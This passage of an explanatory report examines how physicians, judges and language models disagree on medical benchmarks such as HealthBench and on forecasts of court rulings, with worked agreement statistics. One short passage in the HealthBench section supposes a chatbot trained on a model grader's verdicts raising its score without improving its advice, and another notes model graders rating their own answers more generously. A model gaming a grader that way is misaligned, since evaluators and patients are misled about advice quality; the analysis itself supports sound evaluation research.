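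The percentages are also hard to compare because they allow different margins. One point on the Bond scale is 20% of the maximum, twice the margin in the other tasks. In the management cases, scores are added up across questions, so a grader who is generous on one question and strict on the next can match a colleague who is neither. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, is highest for the six unpublished cases and much lower for the journal's cases than for the management cases. Buckley and colleagues calculated the management kappa on individual questions, so its value of 0.90 shows that the graders' agreement was not just a product of adding up the scores.

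They also describe physician agreement as an upper bound on how well an automated grader can agree with physicians, but one of their own results exceeds it. On a fifth task, which scored written clinical reasoning, two physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, agreed with the physicians' final score 82% of the time. Like a majority vote, that final score is easier to match than a single physician's grade, because it often reconciled or averaged two grades.

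Agreement on a score also does not make it a good measure of diagnosis. The same researchers showed GPT-5 only the opening words of 50 journal cases published after its training data ended, about 40 words or fewer from cases that typically ran to roughly 1,080. The model included the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42% of cases, and got 12% right when it could give only one diagnosis. In one case, it was told little more than that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted, and its first suggestion, a rare brain inflammation associated with ovarian tumours, was correct.

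GPT-5 cannot have known that from her age and sex. Buckley and colleagues suggest that models match a few details to a typical patient. Knowing that the journal prefers rare diseases probably helps too. On some management questions, ten tokens (short pieces of text) of the case were enough for 80% of the marks, which suggests that the rubrics reward general advice. This bears on the management results in *Science*, where o1-preview had a median score of 89% and doctors with conventional resources 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to that study, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians.

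### Seven opinions and no answer key

*How to Evaluate Medical AI*, by Kopanichuk and colleagues, relies on expert opinion alone. Seven resident physicians read 360 patient-doctor chats and each gave three possible diagnoses for every chat. Human experts acted out half of the chats from scripts. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model played the doctor. The physicians disagreed so much that a model's score could change several-fold depending on which of them supplied the reference answers. The researchers therefore divided a model's agreement with the physicians by the physicians' agreement with each other.

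Relative recall is a model's average agreement with the seven physicians divided by the average agreement within the 21 possible pairs of physicians. Agreement here means the share of chats in which at least one of the three diagnoses on one list matches one of the three on the other. A value above 1 means that the model agrees with the physicians more often, on average, than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.92. The paper's conclusion refers to expert consensus, but the physicians never agreed on joint diagnoses, and the models were compared with each physician separately.

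Suppose four of the seven physicians think a patient has gastritis and three think it is an ulcer. Nine of the 21 pairs of physicians agree, or 43%. A model that answers "gastritis" matches four of the seven physicians, or 57%, so its ratio for that chat is 57% divided by 43%, or 1.33. A model that answers "ulcer" gets 1.0. If the patient has an ulcer, the model that answered "gastritis" is wrong but scores higher.

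A more lenient version of the measure divides the model's highest agreement with any physician by the lowest agreement between any two physicians. A model passes if the first figure is higher than the second, and six of the eight models passed on both precision and recall. The software that decides whether two diagnoses match adds uncertainty. It was right on 98% of test pairs, but one of the paper's examples treats pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition, as the same diagnosis.

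In the scripted chats, the person playing the patient knew which disease they were portraying. The researchers could have scored both the physicians and the models against that disease to see whether the models that agreed most with the physicians were also right most often.

### Pooling several doctors' diagnoses

Confirmed answers also make it possible to test whether a group of doctors does better than its individual members. In an open-ended diagnosis, unlike a yes-or-no question, the most common answer can be right even when most of the doctors are wrong. Suppose that nine doctors each independently have a 20% chance of naming the right disease, roughly the average in the Microsoft study, and that their wrong answers are all different. At least two of them will name the right disease 56% of the time, making it the most common answer, so the group would be right more than twice as often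 as its typical member.

As with the blurred scans, combining doctors' answers gains nothing if every doctor solves the same easy fifth of the cases and nobody can solve the rest. Pooling also doesn't correct shared errors, such as mistaking a rare cancer for a common infection. The doctors in the Microsoft study averaged 19.9% and the best scored 41%, so some evidently solved cases that others did not, and there was something to gain from combining their answers.

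Nori and colleagues pooled their AI system's answers but not the doctors'. Combining several simulated panels raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%. The panels all ran on o3, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, whereas a group of doctors could include a specialist who has seen the disease before. The study collected diagnoses from about 14 doctors for each of the 56 cases, enough to compare the most common answer with the confirmed one.

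## HealthBench: physicians grading the answers of chatbots

No later test can confirm that a chatbot gave a parent good medical advice, whereas a tissue sample can confirm a diagnosis. The reply may be accurate and still leave out a warning, or word it in a way the parent can't follow. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark for such replies. Physicians wrote down what a good reply should contain, and a model checks each reply against their list. OpenAI also had physicians grade the same replies separately, so other researchers can study how often doctors disagree.

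### How a reply earns points

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the chatbot must answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for something the reply should do and negative for an error or a danger. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades each criterion as met or not met, with no partial credit.

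In the invented item below, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old with a fever.

| Criterion | Points | Grader's verdict on one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the dose depends on the child's weight | +8 | Met |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as a stiff neck or unusual drowsiness | +7 | Met |
| Says how long to wait between doses | +6 | Not met |
| Uses words that a parent without medical training would understand | +3 | Met |
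| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −9 | Not met |

According to *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a reply's score is the total points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible positive total. This reply earns 18 of 24 points, or 75%. If it had also recommended aspirin, it would have earned 9 of 24, or 37.5%. A model's overall score is its average across conversations.

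Suppose the reply mentions drowsiness but not a stiff neck. One physician might say that it meets the second criterion, and another that it doesn't, because the criterion calls for a list and the reply gives only one sign. The reply would score 75% by the first physician's judgment and 46% by the second's, even though they agree about the medicine.

### How often the physicians agreed

OpenAI checked the grader using 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting data, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply judged against one criterion, and most were judged by two physicians. The physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

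Much of the 77.5% agreement between physicians would be expected by chance. Two physicians who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would both say it in 59.3% of cases and both say "not met" in 5.3%, so they would agree on 64.6%. Kappa is therefore (77.5 − 64.6) / (100 − 64.6), or about 0.36. This treats every case as having two graders; counting pairs of physicians instead gives about 0.38. Both values fall between the 0.28 for major depression in the psychiatric field trials and the 0.45 for atypia in the biopsy study.

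When one physician said that a reply met a criterion, a second agreed about 85% of the time, but when one said that it did not, a second agreed only about 51% of the time. Physicians therefore agreed less about failures, which are the most important thing for a benchmark to detect.

Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade the same replies in their Japanese version of HealthBench. The agreement rate was similar, at 75.6%, but kappa was higher, at 0.51. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 50%, so the physicians must have said "met" about as often as "not met". The difference in kappa comes mostly from how often replies passed, so it doesn't show that Japanese physicians agree more.

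### GPT-4.1 compared with a second physician

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. This average penalises a grader that always gives the same verdict. One that always said "met" would get 0.87 on the first score and 0 on the second, for a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation.

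Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 0.709 to the limit set by physicians' disagreement rather than to a weakness of the model. They are right that there is a limit, because when two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other. No grader can therefore agree with more than about 89% of the individual judgments.

But 0.709 is not obviously at that limit. If we pool all the judgments and treat every case as having two graders, a second physician would score about 0.68. A grader that matched every unanimous pair, and one physician in every split pair, could reach about 0.86. A perfectly accurate grader would probably score less, because two physicians sometimes make the same mistake. If physicians' mistakes are independent and equally likely on every case, the perfectly accurate grader would score about 0.78. If the disputes all come from cases where each physician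 is effectively guessing, it would do no better than the second physician.

GPT-4.1 could therefore be close to the limit or well short of it, depending on whether the disputes are scattered or concentrated. Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict the disputes from features of the text, which is weak evidence that they are scattered. If they are, a better grader could still improve on GPT-4.1.

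### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also broke down the variation in the physicians' verdicts. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall accounted for 2.4% of it, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise, the case-by-case and day-to-day variation described earlier.

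That overstates the noise, because the statistical model has no term for the reply itself. Some replies list the warning signs and others don't, and even if every pair of physicians agreed on every case, those differences between replies would still end up in the leftover share.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians who judged the same case disagreed 22.0% of the time. Half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance within cases, and the total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variation. All but 2.4 points of that is part of the 81.8%. The rest of the 81.8%, more than 20 points, reflects real differences between replies that the physicians agreed on.

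Most of the disagreement has no known cause. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of the seven physicians furthest from the norm lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The rate differed slightly across the 26 medical specialties overall, but no two specialties differed significantly. Physicians were no more likely to agree when judging a case in their own field, though the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

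Criteria that called for a value judgment, such as whether a reply was appropriately cautious, led to somewhat more disputes than factual ones, but this distinction explained about 1% of the variation. The distinction is also unreliable, because the three language models that classified the criteria differed in the share they labelled as value judgments, from 71% to 91%.

Physicians also split more often on borderline replies. They disagreed in 38.5% of cases where most said the reply failed, compared with 1.9% where nearly all said it passed. This is partly true by definition, because a near-unanimous verdict leaves little room for disagreement. When the researchers measured each reply's quality without the judgment in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

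### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest result concerns conversations with missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the conversation by its kind of uncertainty. Some conversations were ambiguously worded or lacked information that the user could have supplied. Others gave enough information, but the medical question had no settled answer.

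| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Graders could agree even where the medical evidence was unsettled because, as with the management cases, they only had to decide whether a reply met a criterion. Two physicians who know that the evidence is mixed can easily agree on whether the reply says so. But when a user has not mentioned a pregnancy or a current medicine, each physician has to imagine the patient. One who pictures a healthy adult may accept a reply that another, who pictures someone on blood thinners, would fail.

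A second set of labels gave a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation gave too little context and on 25.8% of cases where it gave enough. Among the benchmark's seven themes, they disagreed most often on the one about asking the user for more context, at 30.0%.

Even if fuller conversations reduced the dispute rate in the 3,420 cases with missing information to 13.2%, the rate for all 8,526 would drop from about 19% to 13%, so most disputes would remain. This estimate assumes that the missing information causes the extra disputes, but the reported comparison doesn't account for which criteria the physicians were applying in each group. If conversations with missing information tend to have vaguer criteria (such as "asks for relevant details"), the criteria cause some of the gap. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes.

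Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that much of the limit is "structural". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the features they tested do not explain the disputes. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians graded, so nearly every dispute is a one-to-one tie that does not show which verdict most doctors would choose. The lack of repeat gradings adds to the uncertainty.

Averaging the verdicts of more physicians would give a steadier estimate of medical opinion. At a kappa of 0.36, the average verdicts of two separate panels of five physicians should correlate at about 0.74.

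### Why disagreement does not cap the points

Disagreement among physicians limits how closely a grader can match them, but it does not limit the score a chatbot can earn on HealthBench. GPT-4.1 marks each reply against the criteria, and no physician's verdict is used in the score. A reply that GPT-4.1 marks as meeting every positive criterion and no negative one gets 100%, even if physicians would disagree about it.

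According to The Decoder, replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' own replies when HealthBench launched. This suggests that physicians' agreement with each other does not set the maximum score.

Disagreement affects what the points mean. Suppose GPT-4.1 differed from a given physician about as often as a second physician would. It would then give about 85% to a reply that met every positive criterion in the first physician's view, because it would reject some of the criteria, and about 49% to a reply that met none, because it would accept many by mistake. An improvement from 40% to 60% by the first physician's standard would raise the measured score by only about 7 points. These figures are based on the 34 recurring criteria, and the grader's real error rates may be different.

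The 85% score for an excellent reply in this example assumes that its writer didn't know the grader's habits. A developer who trained a chatbot on the grader's verdicts could raise the score without improving the advice. This risk is more serious when rubrics are used as rewards in training.

If a noisy grader compresses the differences between chatbots, their scores should lie close together. For *InclusionMed*, a comparison of medical benchmarks, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran eight current models of widely differing strength on HealthBench. The scores varied so little that the researchers left HealthBench out of their index. Compression by a noisy grader is one possible reason, but the models may also be about equally good at these conversations.

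### Different graders and different countries

Scores can depend on which model does the grading. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which three strong models from different families graded the same HealthBench replies. Only the results from GPT-4.1 and Gemini differed significantly from each other. In a German test of nine model graders, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), four of five models rated their own answers more generously than graders from other families did. Physicians in that test declined to give a verdict more often as the questions got harder. Seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time, so a model grader's score gives very little indication of which questions were hard to judge.

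*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which used HealthBench data among other sources, reports that clarifying the rubrics made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined a set of HealthBench replies, 77% of which clinicians had judged incomplete. Models asked to make the same judgment without examples called nearly all of them complete. More detailed rubrics made the models flag more replies as incomplete, but the models could still hardly tell complete replies from incomplete ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66. This does not contradict GPT-4.1's better result on single criteria, because judging completeness as a whole is harder than checking one named item.

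The physicians who wrote the criteria also made choices that other physicians might disagree with. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes deriving criteria from medical guidelines, criticises HealthBench's point values because the people who set them gave no explicit reason for ranking one item above another. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) adds that the criteria favour exhaustive, risk-averse replies. A doctor who replied with a short answer and one good follow-up question would lose points.

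Some grading criteria depend on the country. Hisada and colleagues worked with eight Japanese physicians to adapt 79 conversations, changing emergency numbers, blood-pressure categories and drug names. In a conversation about cough syrup, just swapping in a Japanese brand would have penalised a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. When they compared the adapted version with a plain machine translation, the grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when a model simply graded again. The ranking of 18 models stayed largely the same, so errors on individual items can apparently cancel out in a ranking, even though the score on any one conversation remains unreliable.

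### MedHELM's jury of models

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of medical benchmarks from Stanford and its partners, compared a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 with 20 clinicians. Both groups rated 31 notes on patient visits and 25 answers to patients' questions for accuracy, completeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. The jury's agreement with the clinicians, measured by intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was 0.47, while the clinicians' average agreement with each other was 0.43. On this figure, the models seem to have judged better than the clinicians.

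The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty, since the jury's interval ran from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury's agreement was lower than the clinicians' on visit notes (0.31 versus 0.46) but higher on patients' questions (0.63 versus 0.52).

The comparison also favours the jury because Bedi and colleagues compared its average rating with the clinicians' average, but compared the clinicians with each other one pair at a time. As with the retinal specialists and the panels of pathologists, an average is easier to match than an individual. BERTScore, a program that measures how closely a text resembles a reference text, also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, so a higher score here is weak evidence that a program judges medicine as well as a doctor does.

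Bedi and colleagues had already rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness, so the jury's lead can't be due to greater consistency, with less level noise, which is the explanation Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They also call the clinicians' 0.43 substantially higher than their own 2.4%. But the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in strictness, so a low value is good, while the 0.43 measures how well clinicians agree. A better comparison for the 0.43 in the HealthBench data is the kappa of about 0.36.

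Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), physicians and models decided only whether a clinical summary contained a given fact. A jury of ten models agreed with the majority verdict of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, although the confidence intervals overlap.

### HealthBench Professional

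In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor built from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an outside review of the benchmark, describes how physicians made the reference answers, which are again rubrics. One physician held a conversation with the model, wrote the criteria and rated the model's reply from 1 to 7. Another reviewed the conversation for realism and difficulty and checked the rubric. A final adjudication settled ambiguities and confirmed the medical content. At least three physicians handled every example. The 190 contributors, from 50 countries, narrowed 15,079 candidates to 525 tasks, chosen to include many difficult ones. About a third of the tasks come from deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

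This review is closer to the retina specialists' adjudication than to a vote, and it should catch slips such as a wrong dose in a criterion. It is less likely to catch preferences the physicians share, because reviewers start from a colleague's finished rubric instead of writing their own. OpenMFM gives no agreement rate for the physicians, and an adjudicated rubric does not record what they disagreed about.

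The physicians' own scores are indirect evidence. OpenAI asked doctors in the relevant specialty to complete the same tasks, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. GPT-5.4 graded the replies, and long ones lost points.

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
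| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

Specialists who could look anything up earned less than half of the available points on questions about patient care. Some may have given poor advice, but it seems more likely that many gave reasonable advice that left out items another physician had listed, which is a form of disagreement about what a good reply contains. The grader may also have missed points that the specialists made in their own words. Working conditions also affect scores. On the rubrics of *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, physicians with ample time and reference books scored higher than physicians answering patients online as usual.

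ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4, scored 64.1 on writing tasks, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 34.6. Such a large gap probably reflects differences in how the two lay out a document as well as in what they know. Disagreement among physicians evidently did not limit the scores to the physicians' own level.

Nie and colleagues ran HealthBench Professional on current models and sorted the criteria by what they test. The ten best models met a median of 66.1% of the weighted criteria on gathering or clarifying information, the lowest of eight categories, and 79.7% of those on adapting to the patient's circumstances. The lowest category matches the area where doctors disagreed most on the original HealthBench. Chatbots may be bad at asking questions, or physicians may differ about which questions a reply should ask. To tell which, researchers could have several physicians grade the same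 replies on those criteria and see whether the models fail mainly where the physicians agree.

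## Predicting what courts decide

Even when lawyers disagree about who will win a lawsuit, researchers can score a forecast against the court's ruling, just as they scored difficult diagnoses against a later test. But judges on the same case sometimes disagree too, and a different bench might have decided it the other way. A forecaster could in principle get every past ruling right, though nobody could have foreseen some of them from the case file alone.

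### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers across the United States to pick a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the least they would count as a win and estimated the chance of achieving it. The researchers later learned how 481 of the cases had ended. The lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% of them met their goal.

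| Client | Lawyers | Average estimate | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Criminal prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% |

Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% were overconfident, estimating 81% on average and succeeding 63% of the time. Among all the lawyers, those who put their chances at 45% or less estimated 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no more realistic than those with less. Asking some lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before they gave an estimate did not make their estimates more realistic either. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers' need to appear confident may keep them overconfident throughout their careers.

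The 57% does not measure how well lawyers predict rulings, because about 59% of the cases settled, only 31% went to trial, and each lawyer chose the goal and then worked towards it. Both sides can also meet their goals in the same settlement, which is why the success rates of the two civil groups add up to more than 100%. Only one lawyer forecast each case, so the study did not test how often two lawyers would agree.

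Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, compared forecasts by legal specialists with those of a statistical model for every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. They collected both forecasts before the judges heard each case, and the model used only general characteristics of the case. According to Epstein (2004), in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, the specialists were appellate lawyers and legal scholars, while the model assumed that decisions depend largely on politics and the facts.

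The model did better than the specialists. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of French custody rulings that also reviews earlier forecasting research, reports that the model was 75% accurate. The Court tends to accept appeals that could plausibly succeed, so always predicting a win for the side that appealed is right nearly 68% of the time. The model beat that rule by about seven percentage points in a single term, and the Court hears only several dozen cases a term, so some of the advantage may be luck.

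Ruger and colleagues found that the specialists were best at predicting the most ideologically extreme justices and had difficulty with the centrists, whose votes often decide close cases. The specialists also did comparatively better on cases about judicial power. Combining many people's forecasts may help. Zambrano lists a 2017 test in which a crowd reached 80.8% accuracy on 450 Supreme Court cases, though these were not the cases the specialists predicted. The model was scored against the actual rulings, so the specialists' mistakes did not limit its score, as with the confirmed diagnoses.

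### How often judges split

Judges who hear a case together usually agree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights for 17,604 decisions, each about whether a state had breached one article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Three judges hear cases covered by well-established case law, seven hear many of the others, and 17 sit in the Grand Chamber. Only about 7% of the decisions were split, and a single judge dissented in about 60% of the split seven-judge votes.

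Even if every split vote had been as close as four to three, two judges from the same bench would have agreed about 96% of the time. Pathologists matched the expert panel on 75% of breast biopsies, but judges discuss a case before they vote, which makes them look more consistent by comparison. A judge with a minor doubt may also join the majority, so a low rate of dissent doesn't prove that the cases were easy.

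Votes were slightly more divided when the accused state ranked high on a democracy index. They were also more divided when the Court regarded the applicant as vulnerable, a term the Convention does not define.

Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, on the Court's earlier cases and tested it on later ones. The model received the facts as stated in the Court's judgment and the articles that the applicant said the state had breached. Its F1 was 68.0 overall, 69.3 on the 1,463 unanimous decisions and 53.7 on the 112 split ones. Leaving out the split decisions would raise the score by only about one point, so most of the model's shortfall came from decisions on which the judges had agreed.

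The researchers also compared the model's probabilities with the share of judges who voted each way. If six of seven judges find a violation and the model gives it a 50% chance, the difference is 36 points. On split decisions, the average difference was 41 points. If the splits in the test followed the usual pattern, a model that answered 50% every time would have had an average difference of about 24 to 30 points. LegalBERT often gave confident predictions in cases that divided the judges, and closely divided cases were hardly any more difficult for it than those with one dissenter.

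### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think a model should learn to predict the disagreement itself. Barbara Plank, one of the researchers on the split-vote study, has written about "human label variation", the differences between people's answers that remain when nobody has made a mistake. *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, makes a similar case. On this view, recording a six-to-one vote only as "violation" leaves out that a qualified judge found the other answer more persuasive.

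Courts suit this view because a judge who dissents has considered the case and seldom dissents by accident. Xu and colleagues expect careless errors to be insignificant in these votes. They therefore retrained their model on the votes, so that a six-to-one decision counted as 86% "violation" and 14% "no violation". On split decisions, the model's average difference from the judges barely changed, from 41.0 to 40.7 points, and its overall F1 fell from 68.0 to 65.2. Because 93% of the decisions were unanimous, the votes added little information. The method might do better where disagreement is common, as it is among doctors who grade retinal photographs.

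Others regard the same variation as a fault to correct. Zambrano describes research that aims to use AI to make rulings more consistent. In one Chinese project, Wang Yuzhong and colleagues trained a separate "virtual judge" on each region's criminal sentences, then measured how much these models differed on the same cases. The concern is that noise in sentencing is unfair. A model that reproduces judges' disagreement also reproduces this unfairness. That is acceptable in a tool that warns a client but not in one that recommends sentences.

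The share of judges who favour an outcome also differs from the chance that a court will reach it. If 86% of a large pool of judges would find a violation and the court picks seven of them at random, the majority will find a violation about 99% of the time. A lawyer advising a client needs the 99% figure, while a scholar studying how settled the law is needs the 86%. In medicine, neither figure necessarily matches the chance that a patient is ill, because most doctors can miss the same sign, as they did with faint dots on the retina.

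### Learning how individual judges decide

If each judge differs from the others in a consistent way, a model that knows which judges are hearing a case can learn their patterns, so disagreement between judges need not reduce its accuracy. Google's researchers took a similar approach when they modelled each eye doctor separately.

Zambrano tested this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about which parent a child should live with. French law gives judges wide discretion in these cases and lists factors to consider without ranking them. Profiling named judges is a crime in France, so the study replaced their names with dictionary words. A language model extracted facts from each ruling, such as each parent's request, the child's wishes and any history of abuse. Simpler models then predicted whether the child would live with the mother (67% of rulings), the father (22%) or both in turn (11%).

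Thirteen "specialist" models each learned from one presiding judge's rulings, and a "generalist" learned from the 11,975 rulings of all the remaining judges. The best specialist had an F1 of 92.9, compared with 82.6 for the generalist, even though each specialist learned from at most a few hundred rulings. With one type of model, 9 of the 13 specialists beat the generalist in one run and 11 did in the other.

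The evidence is weaker than those figures make it seem. Each specialist was tested on only 62 to 165 rulings, and one judge's test had only seven in which the parents shared custody. Zambrano changed only the balance of the three outcomes in the training data between the two runs, yet one judge's specialist went from the lowest score (76) to the third highest (86). Each specialist was also tested on its own judge's cases, so it may have scored well because those cases were easier.

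Testing several models on the same cases is fairer. Zambrano did this and concluded that the individual patterns do not transfer from one judge to another. But most of the 13 judges sat in different cities, so some of the differences may come from local populations or courts.

Other evidence suggests that a judge's identity matters. Zambrano reports an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time. The surnames may also have revealed which country was accused, because the judge from that country normally sits on the case. Zambrano also describes research on asylum decisions in which the judge's identity predicted the outcome better than the legal grounds of the claim did. A model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when the researchers limited the data to six judges who granted asylum either very often or very rarely. The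 improvement came largely from learning which judges tend to refuse.

### Forecasting lawsuits before they end

A useful forecast has to rely on what was known before the decision, but researchers sometimes report very high accuracy because they use texts that reveal the result. France's highest court introduces an appellant's argument with slightly different words when it rejects an appeal, and Zambrano suspects that this explains why two models scored 97% or more on its rulings.

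Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, followed this rule in 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. The cases contained 835,190 filings and orders. At each one, a model estimated how likely the plaintiff was to win, lose or settle, using only documents that predated the final decision. The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

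The outcome the model rated most probable was correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement. When the model gave an outcome a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time for wins and 95% for losses. These forecasts covered only about one document in twenty.

These figures count each document separately, so a lawsuit with 50 filings counts 50 times. Long cases were harder to predict from the start, so accuracy per lawsuit might be higher. Some of the reference answers are also wrong, because the researchers counted a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the court record showed only a dismissal. Even a perfect forecaster would score below 100%, because correct predictions of these settlements would be marked wrong.

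The strongest predictors were the results of similar earlier cases, which the model found by comparing the texts. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler version that used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of party. The full model was 61% accurate, compared with 58% for the simpler one, and most of the gain came in cases that were already fairly clear.

The researchers sorted the test documents into fifteen equal groups by how uncertain the full model was. In the most predictable group, the two versions disagreed on only 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the least predictable group, they disagreed on 45%, and each was right about equally often. Additional filings did not help much either, since among cases of the same final length, forecasts made late in a case were on average no more certain than early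 ones.

The law may not determine who should win the hardest cases, so two competent judges could decide them differently. Lera and colleagues say their data fit this explanation, but also fit one in which the deciding information, such as the strength of a witness or a private offer, never reached the public record. If the information exists but isn't public, a better-informed forecaster could still improve. Lera and colleagues describe the predictability they measured as a lower bound.

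Information about judges and law firms added little in this study, which seems to contradict Zambrano's result. But the facts and earlier cases may already reflect much of a judge's influence, and Zambrano deliberately chose an area of law that gives judges unusually wide discretion. The judge's identity probably matters more in custody disputes than in a typical injury claim.

### Why uncertain disputes reach a ruling

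Most studies of court rulings leave out disputes that ended without a decision. The remaining cases are unusual, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in a 1984 paper that Lera and colleagues discuss. The parties go to trial when their disagreement about the plaintiff's chances is large enough to outweigh the money they would save by settling.

Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If the plaintiff thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, a trial is worth $70,000 to it after costs. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50%, it expects a trial to cost it $60,000. The defendant won't offer enough for the plaintiff to accept, so they go to court. If the evidence is strong and the two estimates are 95% and 90%, the plaintiff will accept anything above $85,000 and the defendant will pay up to $100,000, so they can settle. The two sides' estimates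 are more likely to be far apart when the case is close.

Settlement can make lawyers look less accurate than they are. Suppose lawyers predict the right winner in 95% of 800 clear disputes and 55% of 200 close ones, for an overall accuracy of 87%. If 90% of the clear disputes settle but only half the close ones do, courts decide 80 clear and 100 close disputes, and the lawyers' accuracy on those is about 73%. A benchmark built from court decisions would give the lower figure.

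Settlement does not remove all the clear cases. Lera and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third at the highest uncertainty. Many clear cases probably end because a defendant never responds or a judge dismisses a weak claim. The uncertainty measure also produces part of this pattern, because a forecast split evenly between three outcomes gives settlement only a one-third chance. Routine claims in lower courts may therefore include many easy decisions, while appeals involve disputes that the losing side thought were worth the cost of a second hearing.

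### Language models and divided appeal courts

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used even more contested cases, 500 US federal appeals in which one judge, usually on a panel of three, had dissented. The researchers told OpenAI's o1 model to summarise each case in five paragraphs, change the names, and present both sides' best arguments with equal strength. They then asked three other models, 20 times each, which side should win.

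| Model | Answers that matched the court | Questions on which the model gave both answers in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 52.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 46.4% | 50.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance. They report a margin of error of about one point, which treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent. But the answers came from only 500 questions, and the models often gave the same answer when a question was repeated. With 500 independent results, the margin would be about four points, and none of the three scores would differ clearly from chance.

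Low scores are to be expected on these questions. A judge chosen at random from a panel that split two to one agrees with the court's ruling 67% of the time, but only because that judge's own vote helped decide it. An outside judge might agree less often, perhaps only half the time if judges as a whole are evenly divided on such questions. The summaries also removed evidence that might have favoured the winner. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers in each pair differed in the weight given to the arguments.

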